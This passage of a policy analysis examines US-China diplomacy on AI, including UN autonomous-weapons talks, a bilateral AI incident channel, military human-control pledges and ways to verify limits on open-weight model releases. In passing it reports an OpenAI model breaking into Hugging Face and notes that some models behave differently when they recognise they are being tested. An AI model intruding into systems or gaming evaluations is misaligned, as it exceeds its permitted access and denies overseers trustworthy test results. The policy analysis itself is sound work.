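| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | About 60 states | Yes | No |
| REAIM text, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 states | No | No |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | 6 states, 10 companies | No | No |

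None of these texts is binding, and the four military ones apply to armies, not to those who publish models. An army could comply with the American declaration and still download any open-weight model. The Seoul blueprint comes closest to addressing weights, because it urges states to keep AI from helping anyone, including terrorists, get weapons of mass destruction, but it leaves each state to decide what that requires of its developers.

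### Work at the United Nations

The UN's talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has met since 2017, and its latest mandate was to agree on the elements of an instrument in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group's working draft would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and require human control over the rest. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a text. The General Assembly votes by majority, and in December 2024 it passed a non-binding resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, North Korea and Belarus against.

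Even a treaty that every state obeyed would not restrict the release of model weights, because it would regulate how armies use models, not how they get them. The small vision models in today's drones are already public, so only rules about their use could still have an effect.

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. The United States looks unlikely to agree. Four days before Guterres's request, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi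 Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help poorer countries get the technology. Since Beijing promotes open models abroad, it would probably encourage developers to publish most weights. Governments could also use it to discuss which weights to withhold, if the United States ever joined.

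### The United States and China, 2024 to November 2026

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement included no way to verify compliance, and neither government had shown much interest in letting AI make that decision.

The US and China returned to the subject in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the two sides discussed an official AI dialogue but didn't formalise it. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and the main American voice in these talks, described an unusually broad aim for them to CNBC that month. *Bessent* (2026), a blog's account of the interview, quotes him as planning a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models".

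Taken literally, this would end open release of the models in question, because non-state actors can download open weights like anyone else. Bessent was probably thinking of preventing the theft of closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Still, this is the closest either government has come to putting weight release on the agenda.

Bessent also thought that China was willing to talk only because it was behind. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, the plan was to start from American practices and values and "roll those out to the world". The United States is now in a weaker position to do that. In October, China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3 per cent behind American ones on benchmark scores, down from 9 per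 cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year.

On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, China's vice-premier for economic policy, in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. China's commerce ministry counted this round of trade talks as the first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

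Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, describe that summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. On 26 September, however, both governments published statements. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists the results that matter here:

- a communication channel for AI-related incidents
- a further AI dialogue in November
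- a memorandum, still to be signed, on crisis communication between the two militaries

The Chinese statement was a page long and gave few details. A week later, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the alert system as something Washington would propose, which suggests that the leaders had agreed on the idea and little else.

On 10 November, Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted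 that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

### What came out of Shenzhen

It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place as a separate session. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither Bessent's account of the trip on CNBC nor the official Chinese account mentions a round of the dialogue. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for that month.

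The meeting produced a pledge, at least by the American account. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent called it one of the main achievements of the trip. In one version of the pledge, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, no "major military operation" should start without a human. Ships' automatic guns already fire at missiles without human approval, so both navies would break the broad version soon after combat began. The narrow version is easier to keep because each government can decide for itself what counts as major.

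China's account of the meeting is vaguer. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI "under human control", but does not mention a military agreement. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

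### The incident channel and open weights

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel could become the first American-Chinese mechanism designed for AI crises, and that it doesn't require the two sides to trust each other first. Both sides would need named contacts, a shared way of grading incidents and a procedure for emergencies.

Contacting a rival government to explain an incident makes sense when the model is closed. If the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, the US government could have called the Chinese government and explained what happened.

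The channel is poorly suited to open-weight models. Bessent wants each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its models, but Moonshot can't see what people do with their copies of Kimi K3. If a gang in a third country altered K3 and used it to attack an American power company, Beijing would probably learn of it from the news. Washington could then use the channel to ask whether China was behind the attack, and China could deny it and offer evidence, for example by helping to trace the gang's servers. A denial alone would carry little weight, because a guilty government would also deny involvement.

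The channel also needs someone to answer it. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Lim and Kok add that the plan so far leaves out private companies, which will usually be the first to know that a model has done something alarming.

### Why agreement is hard

The United States and China each want to win the competition that an agreement would restrain. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Trump said, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, 2026, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*). Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that they value AI so much for competition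 that it is very hard for them to act aggressively together.

Limits on open-weight models would hurt China more than the United States, since Chinese companies publish the best ones. Chinese negotiators would therefore see a ban on strong open releases as a concession and could reasonably ask for something in return, most obviously chips. But the United States kept chips out of the September talks, and on 16 November, three days before the leaders met, it tightened its chip restrictions again. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the new curbs to strain the détente.

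Mistrust makes an agreement even harder. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the charge groundless. An agreement would have to cover these companies' releases, so American officials would be asking for test results from developers they had just accused of theft.

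The governments also haven't agreed on what is dangerous. At a Brookings event in October, James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, was asked whether arms control was the right framework. "The short answer is no," he replied, citing different perceptions of risk and a lack of data to negotiate with, China Daily reported. Standards and guidelines seemed more realistic to him.

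*玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the November US-China talks begin by defining what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. It also raised deepfakes that damage public trust, which few American officials would put in the same class as pathogens. The two sides also use different names for the technology. The White House announced in September that both would call it "super intelligence", but Chinese statements have continued to call it AI.

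Hacking may be the hardest capability to agree on, because the United States and China both do it. In November, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" because criminals use them for cyberattacks, but the US government wants such models for its own cyber units. Agreeing on pathogens is easier, since neither state is likely to want strangers to be able to make them.

Developers in other countries, such as France and South Korea, can also release open-weight models. They are well behind, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the best of them trailed the two largest powers by nine months, an agreement between those two would delay the release of strong open models by only nine months. It would also leave that developer the whole market for such models, giving it a reason to hurry. The two powers would need to bring perhaps half a dozen other governments into the agreement within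 a year. France is already in the Paris Call, which provides at least a starting point.

### What each side could check

In arms control, "national technical means" are the methods a state uses by itself to watch a rival, such as satellites for monitoring missiles. A state can check a rival's published weights by downloading them and testing them on rented accelerators.

| Promise | How a rival could check it | Would a breach show? | Could anyone undo it? |
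| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Don't publish models above a threshold | Download the model and test it | Almost certainly, within days | No |
| Give notice before publishing | Compare the notice with the release date | Certainly | No, but less is lost |
| Don't pass weights secretly to other states | Spies, defectors, intercepted messages | Rarely | Rarely |
| Protect weights from theft | Inspect the developer's security | Often only after a leak | No |
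| Keep humans in charge of attacks | Inspect weapons and their software | Hardly ever | Sometimes |

In most arms control, verification is supposed to give warning. If inspectors find a state enriching uranium, other governments have months to respond before it has a bomb. When a state releases model weights in breach of an agreement, the damage happens at the same moment, so verification can only make punishment certain.

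Certainty is worth something. A state that gains G from breaking a promise, is caught with probability p and then suffers a penalty F will keep the promise if

p × F > G.

A rival is almost certain to notice when model weights are published, so the penalty only has to exceed the gain to deter publication. If a rival would notice a secret transfer only one time in ten, the penalty would have to be ten times as large. Modest threats can therefore enforce an agreement about publishing, but probably not one about secret transfers.

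How either government would punish a breach is less obvious. Retaliating with an equally dangerous model would also hurt the country that released it. The United States could stop licensing chip sales to China, but Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200s it is allowed to buy, so losing them might not hurt much. China could slow rare earth exports, as it did in 2025. Either step would reopen the trade dispute that both leaders have spent a year calming, so a government might ignore a small breach instead.

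Secret transfers of model weights are hard to detect because the files are easy to move. Kimi K3 fits on a portable drive that looks like any other. Copying also leaves the original in place, so inspectors could not detect a transfer by counting what a laboratory holds, as they could with warheads. For the same reason, a company may not discover a theft for months.

A government could also disguise a release as a theft. If the weights of a restricted Chinese model appeared on a file-sharing network, Beijing could blame hackers. That might be true, since the weights of both Stable Diffusion and the first Llama leaked. The governments could agree to hold each state responsible whenever its companies' restricted weights become public, whatever the cause. This would be unfair to a state whose company really was hacked, but it would give both governments a strong reason to improve security at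 their laboratories.

The pledge on human control is the hardest to check. The same drone can be set either to wait for an operator's approval or to act without it, and a technician could change the setting hours after an inspector confirmed it.

### Measuring a model against a threshold

Anyone can download a published model, but two governments could still disagree about whether it was over the limit. GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12 per cent. If the attempts were independent, the standard error would be

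√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410) ≈ 0.016,

so the model's true success rate would probably lie somewhere between 9 and 15 per cent. A threshold of 10 per cent falls inside that range. The real uncertainty is larger, because repeated attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together. Halving it would take about four times as many flaws, so a threshold needs either a very large test or a margin that both sides accept in advance.

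Before a model's release, a rival government can assess it only from the developer's word or a hosted version. Some models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested at a Brookings event that American and Chinese specialists could work on this problem together, because better tests help both sides without requiring either to restrain itself.

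The tests would have to stay private, or developers would train on them. Each country's testing institute could write its own tasks and publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of them, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. After a model's weights came out, each institute would show its tasks to the other, which could use the fingerprint to confirm that they had not changed and then run them again on its own copy of the model. This works only for open weights, since the developer of a closed model can change it between tests, and only for tasks that a government is willing to show a rival. Those may include attacks on old browser flaws but surely exclude the design of pathogens.

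### Announcing a missile test

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other before test launches of their long-range ballistic missiles, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. Each had to give at least 24 hours' notice and state the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile would come down. The agreement didn't limit how many missiles either side could build or fire.

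The 1988 US-Soviet agreement to give notice of ballistic missile launches required very little and was easy to check, because both sides had satellites that could see a launch. Washington and Moscow kept using it after the Soviet Union collapsed and later, when relations were much worse. China has partly adopted the same practice. It told the United States before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, and the Pentagon welcomed the notice.

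Notice before a release of model weights would work much like notice of a missile test. Each state would remain free to go ahead, and its rival would know at once if a release came without notice. But an unannounced model stays in circulation, while an unannounced missile test did no lasting harm once everyone realised what it was. Governments also order missile tests themselves, whereas companies release models on commercial schedules that their governments may not know. And 24 hours is enough time to reassure a radar operator, but far too little to fix security flaws in a browser.

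### The smallest agreement that might work

Kyle Chan of Brookings recommends starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and adding to it over time. Gilad Abiri, who also wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, proposes in the Caixin article that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Together with Bessent's exchange on testing, these ideas suggest a three-part agreement.

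The two governments would first choose a few shared tests, probably of hacking, where the evidence is best and the tasks are least secret. They would then set a common threshold, such as doing clearly better on those tests than every open-weight model already available. This threshold would apply to only a few releases a year. Because it would rise with each release, the governments would also want to review a fixed level.

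When a developer planned to publish a model above the threshold, its government would tell the other government at least 30 days in advance. The notice would include the model's name, release date and test scores. During those 30 days, the developer would let security teams in both countries use a hosted version, without giving them the weights. Neither government could veto the release.

Moonshot has already left time between a model's hosted launch and the release of its weights, without any agreement requiring it. Kimi K3's weights came out eleven days after its hosted launch, and in that time the British and American institutes tested the model and published their findings. For K3.1 Pro, the gap ran from October into November. A rule requiring a 30-day gap would therefore change little for Moonshot. It would be a bigger change for a company like OpenAI, which published gpt-oss on the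 day it announced the model.

Each government would need a way to learn of a release before it happens. China's draft export licensing might provide one, but the American review of new models is voluntary and appears to exclude open ones. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) that California could act first if Washington was slow. A state can't make treaties, but it could require developers that do business there to report planned releases.

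Such an agreement can be criticised for not preventing any release. A government that wanted a dangerous model published would send its notice, wait 30 days and let the company go ahead. Under Commey's formula and illustrative rates, a one-month window gives defenders only an 18 per cent chance of finishing before somebody else has the model. A month's notice would be nearly useless against a model that helped people make pathogens. The agreement could even do some harm if politicians cited it as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

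A promise to withhold a model is worth keeping only if the other side keeps it too, so it requires more trust than these governments have. Advance notice of a release is a more modest measure, but it helps the recipient even if the sender goes on to publish the model. Notice matters most when the sender's own cyber units already have the model, because it lets the other country's defenders start work before the public release.

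Notices would also give each side a record of the other's behaviour. Suppose Washington thinks it equally likely that Beijing is reliable, and would give notice 95 per cent of the time, or unreliable, and would do so 60 per cent of the time. After six releases with six proper notices, the chance that Beijing is reliable rises from 50 per cent to

0.95⁶ / (0.95⁶ + 0.6⁶) ≈ 94%.

These numbers are invented, and a government that keeps a promise requiring little sacrifice may still break one that requires more. But at the rate developers publish, six notices might take two years, and by then the governments would know more about each other. They could use that knowledge to try to set a real limit on the few AI abilities that frighten both.

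These measures don't require a treaty. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, and their officials still have to decide what counts as an incident. The officials could start by including the planned release of any model above an agreed score among the events that warrant a call.
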